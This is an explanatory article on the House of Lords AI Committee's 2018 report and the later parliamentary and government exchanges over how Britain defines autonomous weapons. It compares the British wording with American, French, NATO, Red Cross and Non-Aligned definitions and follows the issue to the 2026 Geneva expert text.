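# The Lords AI Committee's 2018 report "AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?" and the dispute over Britain's definition of autonomous weapons

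## The committee, its report and the government's duty to reply

In April 2018 the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence published *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?*, a survey of about 180 pages on how AI might affect British business, public services, law and defence. The House of Lords is the unelected upper chamber of the British Parliament, and its members are called peers.

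Parliament returned to two of the report's proposals in later years. The first, on weapons, was that the Ministry of Defence should replace its definition of an autonomous system, which the committee considered much more demanding than other governments' definitions. The second was for an "AI code", a single set of ethical rules that companies and public bodies could all adopt.

### How a Lords inquiry works

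A select committee is a group of peers whom the House appoints to examine a matter on its behalf. Some select committees continue from one session of Parliament to the next, but the 2018 committee was "ad hoc". Under the House of Lords' procedural handbook, the *Companion to the Standing Orders and Guide to the Proceedings*, an ad hoc committee takes on a particular task and ceases to exist when that task is complete.

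Since 2019–20 the House has called such bodies special inquiry committees. According to Randalls Monitoring's *Lords Special Inquiry Committees* (2025), peers submit topic proposals (45 for 2025) and the Liaison Committee, which coordinates the Lords' committee work, chooses four. It favours subjects that cross departmental boundaries and that a committee can finish within ten months. AI crossed departmental boundaries, so the business department, the culture department and the new Office for Artificial Intelligence all introduced the government's reply. The Ministry of Defence, whose definition the committee had criticised, was not one of them.

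A select committee can gather evidence, publish its findings and make recommendations. It cannot change the law, and ministers may reject its proposals, but it can expect a written reply. That expectation rests on the Osmotherly Rules, the government's guidance to departments on dealing with select committees, and the commitment is loosely worded. In a January 2015 exchange in Hansard (2015), the official record of debates, a Conservative peer quoted it as a promise to reply "if possible, within two months of publication". Baroness Stowell, then Leader of the Lords, told the House that departments "aim" to meet the two months, and offered to take up individual cases where a reply was late or poor.

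A department that misses the deadline faces little penalty beyond embarrassment. Hansard (2018) records that in March 2018, a month before the AI report came out, the Lords Procedure Committee agreed to start printing the names of late departments. Departments still miss the deadline. In a March 2026 answer published in Parallel Parliament's *House of Lords* (2026), the current Leader counted 29 committee reports since September 2024 that had not had a reply in the recommended time.

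By that standard, the reply to the AI report was fairly prompt. The committee received it on 28 June 2018 (UK Parliament, *Government responds to report by Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, 2018), twelve days after the two-month deadline. The reply, the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee's Report* (2018), is a command paper, a formal government publication that a minister presents to Parliament. It reprints the committee's conclusions and recommendations in full, with the government's answers underneath.

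A debate in the House usually follows. Both debates on the AI inquiry were on motions to "take note" of a report. Peers can speak on such a motion and a minister must respond, but it commits nobody to anything.

### The 2018 committee and its evidence

The House set up the committee on 29 June 2017 and asked it to look at what progress in AI would mean for the economy, ethics and society. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, chaired the thirteen-member committee. The other members were the broadcaster Baroness Bakewell, the film producer Lord Puttnam, the sociologist Lord Giddens, the science writer Viscount Ridley, the Bishop of Oxford, Baroness Grender, Baroness Rock, Lord Hollick, Lord Holmes of Richmond, Lord Levene of Portsoken, Lord St John of Bletso and Lord Swinfen. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report)* (2018) records the debate in which Clement-Jones later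 thanked them for "such a high degree of unanimity" over nine intensive months.

The committee issued its call for evidence on 19 July 2017 and received 223 written submissions. Between October and December, it questioned 57 witnesses in 22 sessions. The news site Verdict reported "more than 200 witnesses", apparently counting each written submission as a witness.

Members also visited the AI company DeepMind in London, a BBC technology team, the trade body techUK, and Cambridge, where they met Microsoft researchers, two start-ups and academics who study the long-term risks of AI. A data science firm taught them to program a neural network, the kind of layered software behind most recent AI, and the National Cyber Security Centre briefed them in private. The inquiry's five guiding questions covered everyday life, opportunities, risks, public engagement and ethics, and none mentioned defence.

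### What the report argued

The report was mainly optimistic. Britain had AI companies, universities, start-ups and legal expertise close together, and the committee thought the country could be among the world's leaders in AI this century. The way to get there, according to the launch announcement, UK Parliament's *UK can lead the way on ethical AI, says Lords Committee* (2018), was "to put ethics at the centre of AI's development and use". Clement-Jones argued, partly on commercial grounds, that an ethical approach would lead the public to trust the technology and see the benefit of using it. The committee also hoped that having settled principles would help Britain influence other countries.

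The committee called "blanket AI-specific regulation" inappropriate at that stage. It wanted existing regulators to do the work, with the AI code as common ground that could later form the basis for statute. Verdict reported nearly the opposite, that the committee wanted AI regulated "before it gets out of hand".

The committee used "AI" to mean narrow AI, systems that do particular tasks. It borrowed its definition from the government's Industrial Strategy (technologies that can do things "that would otherwise require human intelligence") and added only that such systems can usually learn. It set aside artificial general intelligence, a machine with the full range of human abilities, because it saw little or no progress towards one in 2018. The committee did, however, dispute the government's definition of an autonomous system.

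The government's response numbers the committee's conclusions and recommendations from 1 to 74. Many are observations with no request for action. The roman numerals are wrong in places (the fortieth item appears as the forty-fifth), so the paragraph numbers after each item are a more reliable reference. A few examples show the range of items and how differently the government treated them.

| Subject and paragraph | What the committee wanted | The government's answer, June 2018 |
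|---|---|---|
| Data (129) | A review, with the competition regulator, of whether big technology companies were monopolising data | The regulator had made digital markets a priority and was building a technology team |
| Liability (318) | A study by the Law Commission, the law reform body, of whether existing law can cope when an AI system causes harm | The new AI bodies would consider the matter and involve the Law Commission "as appropriate" |
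| NHS (302) | A published framework for sharing patient data by the end of 2018 | Work was going on; no date |
| Skills (182) | More visas for AI specialists, for example by adding machine learning to the list of shortage occupations | "Exceptional talent" visas were going up from 1,000 to 2,000 a year |
| Investment (151) | Part of a £2.5 billion public investment fund to go to small AI firms | No: the fund could not favour one sector |
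| Regulation (386) | No blanket AI law for the time being | Agreed |

The government had to reply to the report, but it did not have to address the substance of each recommendation. Its answer on skills barely meets the committee's request. The committee had already welcomed the extra exceptional-talent visas and said that they would probably not be enough, and the government replied by announcing them again. It answered a proposal for a global summit on AI ethics in London by the end of 2019 with two paragraphs about British leadership that do not mention a summit. Nine recommendations, including the AI code, involved the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, an advisory body that the government was then setting up. The government answered these together at the end of its response, where it welcomed the committee's ideas and deferred decisions until after a public consultation on the Centre's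 role.

### Weapons in the inquiry, and the talks in Geneva

The report covers autonomous weapons in paragraphs 334 to 346, out of more than 400, and in two of its 74 numbered items. The same chapter also covers legal liability and cybercrime. The report's summary does not mention autonomous weapons, and the launch announcement touches on them only in the last of the five principles for the AI code. Verdict led its story with technology giants and lost jobs.

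The committee acknowledged that it had not explored military AI with the depth "that only a full inquiry into the subject could provide". On military uses, it considered only autonomous weapons, because its witnesses saw nothing contentious in uses such as logistics and planning.

The committee had correspondingly little evidence for telling a ministry to rewrite its doctrine. Nearly all the oral testimony behind these paragraphs comes from one session with four people: Noel Sharkey, a professor of robotics at Sheffield; Alvin Wilby, research chief at the defence company Thales; Major Kitty McKendrick, speaking as a visiting fellow of the think tank Chatham House; and Mike Stone, a former chief digital officer at the Ministry of Defence. For the government's side, the committee relied on the ministry's published guidance and a short answer from Matt Hancock, then the digital minister. It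 quotes no defence minister. But its central charge was that the British wording differed from everyone else's, and readers can check that by comparing it with the foreign texts Sharkey supplied.

The wording mattered because of international talks on whether to limit autonomous weapons. A group of government experts has held these talks in Geneva since 2017 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that already bans or restricts arms such as blinding lasers and incendiary weapons. Eighty-six countries took part in the November 2017 meeting, and by then 22 supported a ban on fully autonomous weapons. The group decides by consensus, so a single objector can hold up an agreement, and in June 2018 it still had no agreed definition of autonomous weapons.

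### Following up after a committee has gone

An ad hoc committee no longer exists by the time the government answers its report, so it cannot follow up. Lord McFall of Alcluith, the Senior Deputy Speaker, acknowledged this complaint when he presented a review of Lords committees in October 2019, and he explained the remedy in Hansard's *Review of Investigative and Scrutiny Committees (Liaison Committee Report)* (2019). The former chair can ask the Liaison Committee to look into what has become of the recommendations. If the Liaison Committee agrees, it brings in the chair and three members of the old committee, holds a few evidence sessions and publishes a short report, which the government must also answer.

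The AI inquiry was the first to go through this procedure, according to the Lords announcement in WiredGov's *No room for government complacency on artificial intelligence* (2020). The process was slow. UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Committee* page lists a letter from the Senior Deputy Speaker to the science minister on 27 February 2020 and the minister's reply on 16 September, after the first months of the pandemic. The follow-up report, *AI in the UK: No Room for Complacency*, appeared that December. It mainly argued that the government had spent long enough deciding what the ethics of AI should be and now had to apply them in working systems.

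The British definition of autonomous weapons also received slightly more attention in 2020. The 2018 announcement had not mentioned it. UK Parliament's *No room for government complacency on artificial intelligence, says new Lords report* (2020) mentions the failure to align it with international partners' definitions, though only in a list of further findings below the main conclusions.

The government's second response came in February 2021, four days after the two-month deadline. Peers did not debate the follow-up report until May 2022, about seventeen months after its publication (Hansard, 2022), though McFall's review had recommended a gap of three months. The Liaison Committee has since used a lighter method to follow up some other inquiries, and the House of Lords' *What did Lords Select Committees do in 2024/25?* (2025) mentions follow-up letters to ministers on subjects such as adult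 social care.

The House later appointed a separate committee, chaired by Lord Lisvane, to hold a full inquiry into military AI. UK Parliament's *AI in Weapon Systems Committee* page gives its remit as the use of artificial intelligence in weapon systems. Its report, *Proceed with Caution*, came out more than five years after the 2018 committee's thirteen paragraphs.

### Dates

- **16 April 2018:** the 2018 committee publishes *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?*
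- **28 June 2018:** the committee receives the government's response.
- **19 November 2018:** the House of Lords debates the report.
- **18 December 2020:** the Liaison Committee publishes the follow-up report.
- **22 February 2021:** the government responds to the follow-up report.
- **25 May 2022:** peers debate the follow-up report in Grand Committee.
- **1 December 2023:** the 2023 committee publishes *Proceed with Caution*.

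## What counts as an autonomous weapon: the British definition and the others

The definition that the 2018 committee criticised comes from *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Joint Doctrine Publication 0-30.2), a handbook on drones that the UK Ministry of Defence issued in August 2017 for the commanders and planners who use them. Doctrine guides the armed forces but is not law. The ministry noted, however, that the terms mattered beyond the handbook, because British policy on autonomous weapons and the British reading of international law were both tied to them.

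### The British definition

The handbook separates automated systems from autonomous ones. An automated system responds to its sensors by following preset rules, so anyone who knows the rules can predict what it will do. An autonomous system is "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". It can act on that understanding, and on what it perceives around it, "to bring about a desired state". It can choose between several courses of action "without depending on human oversight and control", although people may still oversee it. Its activity as a whole should be predictable, but its individual actions may not be.

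An aircraft that flies a set route and photographs everything shaped like a tank is automated, however good its software. It would be autonomous if a commander could tell it to keep enemy armour out of a valley, and it understood the purpose of the order, worked out where to look and decided what to do.

The wording first appeared in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2010), a note meant to standardise terms that had "widely differing definitions, even within the UK". The ministry repeated it in *The UK Approach to Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2011). In both notes it said that autonomous systems would "in effect, be self-aware" and would have to understand a situation as well as a human does. No aircraft in service or in development met that standard. The ministry expected people to call many complex machines autonomous, but it would count them as automated if they followed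 rules and lacked human-level understanding.

The 2017 handbook gives the definition but omits the comment on self-awareness, so it is unclear how much understanding a system must have. The ministry probably still meant something close to human understanding, since it added that fully autonomous weapons did not exist and might never exist.

In 2010 the ministry had a legal reason for distinguishing automated systems from autonomous ones. It had procedures for clearing automated systems as lawful, but it foresaw difficulty in clearing autonomous ones, whose actions might be hard to predict. A target-recognition program built on a neural network fits neither definition well. It learns from examples instead of following written rules, and its output on an unfamiliar image can be hard to predict, so it is a poor match for the description of an automated system. It also does not understand a commander's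 intent, which the ministry's definition of an autonomous system requires.

The handbook defines an autonomous *system*, not an autonomous *weapon*. The definition does not mention targets or force, so an unarmed survey aircraft could meet it. But the ministry applied the same test to weapons in the chapter on law, where "fully autonomous weapons systems as we describe them" are machines that can understand higher-level intent and decide what to do without depending on humans. It is therefore fair to compare the definition with other countries' definitions of autonomous weapons.

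The wording also affected what Britain promised. In 2011 the ministry said it had no intention of developing systems that "operate without human intervention in the weapon command and control chain", a promise that does not depend on the meaning of "autonomous". In 2017 it wrote that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. Under its own definition, this ruled out only machines that nobody could yet build. The campaign group Article 36 calls the definition "narrow and futuristic" for that reason in *The new UK joint doctrine note, definitions of autonomy, and human control*, its response to the handbook.

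The handbook also commits Britain to keeping its weapons under human control at all times. This commitment does apply to existing weapons, but it is loose, because a weapon may run in an automatic mode as long as a person has set its parameters.

The ministry's word "automated" could cover aircraft that many other governments would call autonomous weapons. In 2011, under the heading "Increasing Automation", it considered an unmanned aircraft that fires based on data from its own sensors, without referring to a human. It thought such an aircraft would be "only a small technical step" beyond one that finds a target and reports it, and would be lawful if the control system could properly apply the laws of war.

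### The other definitions

By February 2021 the ministry had moved to NATO's definitions of "automated" and "autonomous". The UK Government's *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), its reply to the follow-up report, includes a table of definitions from Britain, the United States, France, NATO, the International Committee of the Red Cross and the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of states that speaks collectively in the Geneva talks. The British entry for "autonomous weapon system" reads "No operative definition", meaning that the ministry applied no definition of such weapons when making policy.

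| Whose definition | What it defines | What qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2017 | Autonomous system | Understands "higher-level intent and direction" and can choose a course of action without depending on humans |
| NATO (by 2021 also Britain, the US and France) | Autonomous system | "Decides and acts to accomplish desired goals" within set limits, using what it knows and a changing picture of the situation; may act unpredictably |
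| United States | Autonomous weapon | After activation, can "select and engage targets without further intervention" by a human operator |
| France | Autonomous weapon | Has "a total absence of human supervision" and no link to the chain of command; targets and fires without human approval |
| Non-Aligned Movement | Autonomous weapon | Selects and engages a target "without the direct control or supervision of a human" |
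| Red Cross | Autonomous weapon | Selects targets (which includes searching, detecting and tracking) and attacks them without human intervention |

The British and NATO definitions are of autonomous systems rather than weapons, unlike the other four. NATO's is easier to meet than Britain's old one because it doesn't require the system to understand intent. But NATO classes a system as automated if it follows preset rules to a predictable result, so a gun that fires by rule is still automated, as it was under the old British terms. Britain loosened its definition of an autonomous system when it adopted NATO's terms, but it still had no view on what makes a weapon autonomous.

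The table is now more than five years old, and not all of its entries are current. The UK Ministry of Defence has withdrawn its 2017 handbook, *Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, and the publication's web page names a general doctrine on air power as the replacement. The ministry's *UK Terminology Supplement to NATOTerm* (2023) still gives NATO's terms priority over British military definitions, telling readers to try an English dictionary and NATO's terminology first. Other British definitions have also circulated. POST's *Automation in Military Operations* (2022), a briefing from Parliament's science office, quotes the defence research laboratory Dstl, which defines autonomy as a system's use of AI "to determine its own course of action". This definition also leaves out higher-level intent.

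The American definition comes from a Pentagon directive on autonomy in weapons, reissued in January 2023. The core of the directive did not change, according to the Pentagon news article *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023). Scharre (2023), of the Washington think tank CNAS, noted that it still requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The French and Non-Aligned entries are best read as positions held in 2021.

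### Understanding, functions and supervision

The British definition requires the machine to have a certain level of understanding. None of the definitions of autonomous weapons in the table has this requirement. Understanding is also difficult to verify. An inspector can test whether a weapon fires without an operator, but two experts could watch the same machine carry out an order and disagree about whether it understood the order.

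The United States, the Non-Aligned Movement and the Red Cross define an autonomous weapon by whether it selects and attacks targets on its own. The Red Cross and the Non-Aligned Movement call these two tasks "critical functions". An aircraft that takes off, navigates and lands by itself is therefore not an autonomous weapon if a person chooses the target and fires. A much simpler device can be an autonomous weapon if it performs both tasks without a person.

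The definitions differ most on human supervision. Under the British definition, a system can be autonomous even if people are overseeing it. The same is true of the American definition, which depends on whether an operator has to do anything further after switching the weapon on. The French definition excludes any weapon that still has a link to the chain of command, so a government could keep a weapon outside it by maintaining a radio link. The Non-Aligned wording is ambiguous, because a weapon that fires by itself while an operator watches is arguably under "supervision" and so perhaps not autonomous.

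### Four machines compared

The table below shows the differences using particular weapons. The first row is a remotely piloted drone, such as the Royal Air Force's Reaper, whose crew chooses the target and fires. The second is a ship's anti-missile gun, such as Phalanx, which entered service in the 1980s. The gun is in automatic mode with its crew watching.

The third is a loitering munition, a flying bomb that circles over an area, detects a radar by its signal and dives onto it, with no operator involved after launch. The last is an imaginary armed machine that understands a commander's aims, decides how to achieve them and fires without asking permission, but stays in radio contact with headquarters.

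| Machine | Britain, 2017 | United States | France | Red Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted drone | No: its crew makes the decisions | No: an operator selects and engages | No: its crew controls it | No: a human selects and attacks |
| Automatic ship's gun | No: it follows preset rules, so it is automated | Yes: it selects and fires without further intervention | No: its crew supervises it | Yes: it detects, tracks and attacks by itself |
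| Radar-hunting munition | No: it follows a rule and understands no intent | Yes: it finds and attacks the radar after launch | Only if no link remains after launch | Yes: it searches and attacks by itself |
| Machine that grasps a commander's aims | Yes: it understands intent and chooses its own actions | Yes, because it fires without an operator, not because it understands | No, while the radio link lasts | Yes, for the same reason as in the US |

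The British answer on the gun comes from the 2017 handbook, where the ministry lists Phalanx among existing automated systems. The answer on the munition is an inference from the British definition, which requires an autonomous system to understand higher-level intent. A weapon does not need that understanding to home in on a radar signal. The handbook does not treat such a weapon as an unmanned aircraft, because British terminology excludes anything built mainly to deliver a warhead and not designed to be recovered.

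The gun and the munition matter most for the dispute. Both use existing technology to attack targets without an operator deciding on each one. They are autonomous weapons under the American and Red Cross definitions but not under the British one. A British minister and an American official could therefore both have promised restraint on "autonomous weapons" and meant different weapons.

The French definition complicates the committee's charge that Britain was out of step. France also excluded the gun, and it covered the munition only if nobody could communicate with it after launch. So other countries did not all agree, and Britain was not the only one with a high bar, though the two countries used different tests. Britain would call the imagined machine autonomous because it understands its orders, but France would not as long as the machine can report back. A crude munition with no radio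 would be autonomous under the French definition but not the British one.

The British definition is not simply a stricter version of the American one, because it could also cover machines that the American one excludes. If the imagined machine needed human permission before every shot, it would no longer be an autonomous weapon in American or Red Cross terms, because a human would be approving each attack. It could still be an autonomous system in British terms, since the 2017 definition covers a machine that is *capable* of deciding for itself even when people are overseeing it.

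### The 2023 committee and the Geneva text

In *Proceed with Caution*, the 2023 committee suggested a two-level definition. A "fully" autonomous weapon, once switched on, can identify, select and engage targets with lethal force without further action by an operator. A "partially" autonomous weapon has some decision-making autonomy in critical functions such as identifying or engaging a target. The committee dropped understanding as a test and used "fully" in a very different sense from the ministry's. The radar-hunting munition is fully autonomous under the committee's definition but automated under the 2017 handbook's. The "partially" autonomous level also covers weapons that leave one of the steps to a person, which most of the earlier definitions leave out.

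The Geneva experts agreed on a common description in September 2026, but governments could not agree that November on a mandate to negotiate a ban (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The international lawyer Aurel Sari analyses the wording in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). Paragraph 25 of the experts' report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life", without a human operator intervening. This is close to the American and Red Cross approach. A system can meet the description without understanding anything, and a radio link does not by itself exclude it.

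The experts changed the wording several times. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* describes how the chair put "identify" back next to "select and engage" and removed a definition of "lethal". Adding a function can narrow a definition, because a weapon must then perform one more task alone to qualify. The chair added a sub-paragraph to address that concern. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) calls the paragraph "workable and principled", but it refers to the July draft. The chair circulated further suggestions on paragraph 25 on 31 August, according to the document list of UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

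According to an automatic United Nations transcript of the session, the chair explained shortly before the adoption that the group understood the paragraph's description to depend on what a system can do, whatever its designers built it for. Shooting down an incoming missile need not kill anyone, since it has nobody on board, but the ship's gun would seem to qualify if it could also bring down a crewed aircraft.

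On the chair's account, the radar-hunting munition stays within the description if it picks its own targets from a general class, such as radars of a certain type. It may fall outside if the attackers have already identified a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation. The same munition could therefore be an autonomous weapon on one mission and not on the next. These were the chair's understandings and not the adopted text. At the same session, Turkey put on record that it regarded the paragraph as descriptive.

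Sari's main doubt concerns the phrase "operating together". The December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), referred to a "functionally integrated" combination, which limited the description to parts that a weapon needs to work. A missile battery can fire without data from a military weather station, for example, so under that wording the station was not part of the weapon. The chair maintained that the new phrase means the same. Sari disagrees, because in a modern network one sensor may find a target, another may confirm it and a third may guide the attack, and the combination can change from one strike to the next. A sensor might then count as part of an autonomous weapon merely because it could supply targeting data, and governments might have to put it through the legal review that international law requires for new weapons.

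## Whether Britain should have changed its definition: the committee's argument and the ministry's replies

The 2018 committee gave its reasons for opposing the British definition in paragraph 345 of its report and asked for a change in paragraph 346. The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy reprinted both paragraphs in the government's response of June 2018, which included a three-sentence answer from the Ministry of Defence.

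The committee argued that Britain's definition set a far higher bar for autonomy than those of most other governments. It said this limited how far Britain could "meaningfully participate" in international debates on autonomous weapons, or lead them morally. It also warned that without agreed terms, people might end up "stumbling through a semantic haze into dangerous territory", and said the British wording "hamstrings" attempts to reach an international definition.

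The committee concluded that Britain's definition should be "the same, or similar, as that used by the rest of the world". It wanted a panel of military and AI experts to agree the new wording within eight months, by mid-December 2018.

### How well the four claims hold up

The claim about the high bar is the easiest to support, since no weapon in service could meet the British test of understanding a commander's intent. The phrase "the rest of the world" is harder to defend, because other countries had no single definition. France also set a high bar, and the ministry could fairly have asked which country it should copy. Still, the United States, the Red Cross and the Non-Aligned Movement used much the same test. The United States and many non-aligned countries want very different things from the Geneva talks, so their agreement would have given an expert panel a reasonable place to start.

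The claim about participation is true only in a limited sense. A British delegate could discuss the American definition in Geneva without adopting it, and governments that defined autonomy differently had already been holding talks there. But Britain's definition reduced the value of what it said in those talks. Its promise not to develop fully autonomous weapons ruled out much less than a delegate used to the American definition would have assumed, and other governments had good reason to discount the promise once they knew this.

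Britain was one of 21 countries that spoke five to nine times at the March 2026 session in Geneva, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), a count of government positions by the monitoring group Automated Decision Research. This is weak evidence against the committee's argument, because Britain had dropped the disputed wording about five years earlier and the number of speeches is a poor measure of their influence.

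The warning about a "semantic haze" concerns gradual change. Suppose the first version of a drone's software only points out vehicles to the crew, the second recommends one to attack, the third fires unless the crew objects, and the fourth fires without telling them. If all four follow preset rules, the drone stays "automated" under the 2017 definition, and British policy on autonomous weapons never applies to it. Under the American definition, the drone would be an autonomous weapon from the third version on, because it no longer needs the crew to act before it fires.

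Britain had other safeguards against this kind of drift, since it had promised human control and reviewed the legality of new weapons. But a legal review only establishes whether a particular weapon is lawful, not whether the country wants to hand over one more decision to a machine. If the definition set a threshold that weapons could realistically meet, ministers would at least know when to consider that question.

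The claim that Britain was obstructing an international definition is the weakest of the four. The worry was reasonable in 2018, because one government can hold up a text in a group that works by consensus by insisting on its own wording. But Britain had adopted NATO's terms by February 2021, and the Geneva experts did not agree on a description until September 2026. If the British wording had been a main obstacle, agreement should have come sooner after Britain dropped it.

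### "No plans to change"

In June 2018 the ministry answered that it had "no plans to change the definition of an autonomous system". It added that the Geneva experts had not yet agreed on the definition and characteristics of lethal autonomous weapons, and that Britain would keep taking part in the talks and try to reach agreement "at the earliest possible stage". The ministry did not mention the panel or the eight-month deadline, and it did not dispute that Britain's definition differed from those of most other governments.

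It would be sensible for the ministry to wait if an international definition were on its way, since a country that rewrites its doctrine now may have to rewrite it again soon. In 2018, though, no such definition was close. The ministry also answered the committee's criticism of its definition of an autonomous *system* by pointing out that nobody had agreed on a definition of autonomous *weapons*. That could justify having no definition of the weapons yet, but it is hard to see how it justified keeping a test of understanding that the ministry had written itself in 2010, without waiting for agreement in Geneva.

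The committee, too, had confused the two terms. It criticised the definition of an autonomous system in one paragraph and asked for a new definition of autonomous weapons in the next. This later allowed the government to change one definition and leave the other alone.

The ministry gave much the same answer when a peer asked what representations it had received about the definition since the report came out. In a written reply reproduced by Parallel Parliament, it acknowledged "some representations" from parliamentarians, quoted the committee's recommendation and repeated that the talks in Geneva had reached no consensus.

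The fullest rebuttal came from Browne, a Labour peer and former defence secretary, in *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report) Debate*. The Lords held the debate in November 2018, about a month before the committee's deadline for a new wording. Browne spoke only about weapons, and he declared an interest as a consultant to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a group that works to reduce nuclear and other mass-casualty risks. He told the House that the government was waiting for the outcome of an expert discussion that "will never end". The experts had met in August, failed to agree on a definition and recommended another meeting, as they had in previous years.

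Browne had found the circularity in the ministry's position. The Geneva talks could produce a definition only if governments made proposals and compromised, but Britain gave the lack of an agreed definition as its reason for not changing its position, and any other government could have given the same reason.

He was less accurate when he said the definition itself depended on there being no difference between "automatic" and "autonomous". The handbook did distinguish automated from autonomous systems, but it classed every existing weapon as automated.

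Browne also thought the question too important for the committee's proposed panel of soldiers and AI specialists, and asked instead for a broad national conversation that included members of both Houses. He quoted Shahar Avin, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, who argued that such a conversation could give British delegates "a national vision" to take to Geneva. Browne expected little leadership from the United States, Russia or China, and suggested that Britain could work with France and Germany.

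A small panel could have settled the wording of a definition in eight months, but it would have had no authority to decide how much of the decision to kill Britain was willing to give to machines, which was the question Browne wanted people to discuss. He also wanted the treaty's member governments, who were due to meet in Geneva that same week, to take the matter back from the experts and open negotiations on keeping humans in control. In his view, the definition did not have to be settled first.

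### The change of 2021

Peers returned to the definition in paragraph 83 of the follow-up report of December 2020. By then the government was planning an Autonomy Development Centre for military AI, and peers said its work would be "inhibited" unless Britain aligned its definition of autonomous weapons with those of its "international partners". They wanted this alignment to be the centre's first priority.

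This request was easier to satisfy than the 2018 one. It referred to "international partners" instead of "the rest of the world", and Britain's closest military partners already shared a set of terms through NATO. The peers also assigned the job to a body inside defence whose main purpose was to develop the technology, instead of to an independent panel.

In its February 2021 reply, the UK Government accepted much of the committee's reasoning. It agreed that Britain must be able to take part in the international debate and that official definitions should not "undermine our arguments or diverge from our allies". The move to NATO's terms removed the requirement to understand higher-level intent, less than three years after the ministry had said it had no plans to change its definition.

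The government defended having no operative definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system. It called the definition "technically complicated and highly subjective", explaining that some parties used the term for weapons without meaningful human control and others for weapons with some degree of autonomy. It added that there was "no common standard against which to align", since the Geneva talks had not produced a consensus either.

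In its reply, the government dealt with the complaint in paragraph 345 about a particular British wording, but it did not grant the request in paragraph 346 for a definition of autonomous weapons. It was open about this, though it also described Britain as aligned with its key allies. That was true only of NATO's general terms, since the United States and France each also had a definition of autonomous weapons.

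Having no definition was arguably better than having the old one. A foreign official who knows that Britain has not defined the term will ask what a British minister means by it, whereas the 2017 wording seemed to give a clear answer. But without a definition, nobody could say what Britain's earlier promise about fully autonomous weapons covered, though it had covered very little under the old one.

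More fundamentally, the government argued that Britain did not need the category. It considered existing international law, above all the law of armed conflict, and its own rules on weapons development sufficient for the new technology. Under the law of armed conflict, commanders must distinguish soldiers from civilians whether they use a rifle or a self-guiding drone. On that view a special definition is of little use, whereas a government that wants extra rules for autonomous weapons has to say which weapons they cover. The 2018 committee had treated the matter as a question of vocabulary, but by 2021 the real disagreement was about whether autonomous weapons needed their own rules.

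The government also played down the new centre's involvement with weapons, replying that much of the centre's work would go into information, logistics and surveillance. It said the ministry would "continue to review definitions" while preparing a strategy for defence AI.

### Human involvement instead of a definition

The ministry published the strategy in June 2022, with a policy statement opposing weapons that would operate without "context-appropriate human involvement". This shifted the focus from the weapon to the people using it. An official applying the policy to a ship's anti-missile gun asks whether the crew is sufficiently involved in its use, given the circumstances, and does not need to decide whether the gun is autonomous.

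Those circumstances can vary widely. A gun firing at incoming missiles over open sea must act within seconds and endangers few bystanders, so a crew that switches it on and watches may be involved enough. The same arrangement would look reckless for a munition searching for vehicles in a town. A policy based on context can treat the two weapons differently, while a definition based on selecting and attacking targets puts them in one class. The policy also covers existing weapons, which the 2017 promise did not.

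Its weakness is the word "appropriate". The ministry itself judges how much human involvement a situation calls for, and people who agree on every fact about a weapon may still disagree about that. Humans can also be involved at several stages, from design and testing to the moment of firing, so a minister could point to careful design and testing when a critic was asking who decided to shoot.

The 2023 committee was not satisfied with this approach. In *Proceed with Caution*, it again asked the government to adopt an operative definition and offered its own two-level wording as a model. It thought Britain needed a definition to make policy and to play a full part in the international talks. The 2018 committee had made a similar point about participation.

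The government refused in February 2024. It still cited the lack of international agreement, but now also objected that campaigners and some governments wanted a definition as the starting point for a treaty banning certain weapons. It thought such a ban would harm British defence at a time when Russia was at war in Ukraine.

This argument is more substantial than the 2018 one, because a government that opposes a ban has some reason not to supply the wording for it. But Britain could have adopted a definition without committing itself to a ban. The Pentagon has had a definition for years and uses it to decide which weapons need extra scrutiny from senior officials, yet the United States remains among the countries most reluctant to accept binding rules.

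When peers debated *Proceed with Caution* in April 2024, Earl Attlee, a Conservative, defended the refusal on different grounds. He argued that a definition could exclude systems that nobody had yet foreseen. A developer might build a weapon that fell just outside the wording, or new technology might make the wording outdated.

Britain's experience supports him up to a point, since the old wording left out weapons that attacked without an operator's decision. But it left them out because it described a kind of mind. A definition based on what a weapon does can cover inventions its drafters never imagined, since any new machine either needs a person to choose its target or doesn't. Governments can also revise a definition when it stops working. Having no definition avoids excluding unforeseen weapons, but it doesn't cover them either.

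Attlee's worry is more serious for networks. In its June 2025 Strategic Defence Review, the government planned a "digital targeting web" that would connect sensors, commanders and weapons across the armed forces by 2027. It is difficult to say where one weapon system ends in such a network, which is also Sari's objection in EJIL: Talk! to the Geneva experts' description. A British definition that named a single machine as the weapon could miss such a system.

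"Context-appropriate human involvement" would not escape the difficulty, because officials would still have to decide which person's involvement in the network counts.

### Geneva in the autumn of 2026

In 2018 and 2021 Britain could truthfully say that there was no international standard to align with. That argument, the ministry's oldest, lost most of its force on 4 September 2026, when the Geneva experts adopted paragraph 25, their description of lethal autonomous weapons. Governments may still argue over what the agreed text means.

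Browne predicted that the expert discussion would never end. He was wrong about the description, which came almost eight years after his speech, but he has been closer to right about the talks as a whole.

Britain's newer argument, about a ban, has if anything become stronger. The experts were asked to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", meaning the possible contents of an international agreement. Their description is therefore what the government said in 2024 that it feared, a definition at the head of a text that could become law. By early September, according to Automated Decision Research, 76 states had supported opening negotiations based on versions of that text. Seventy of them were parties to the weapons convention, a majority of its members.

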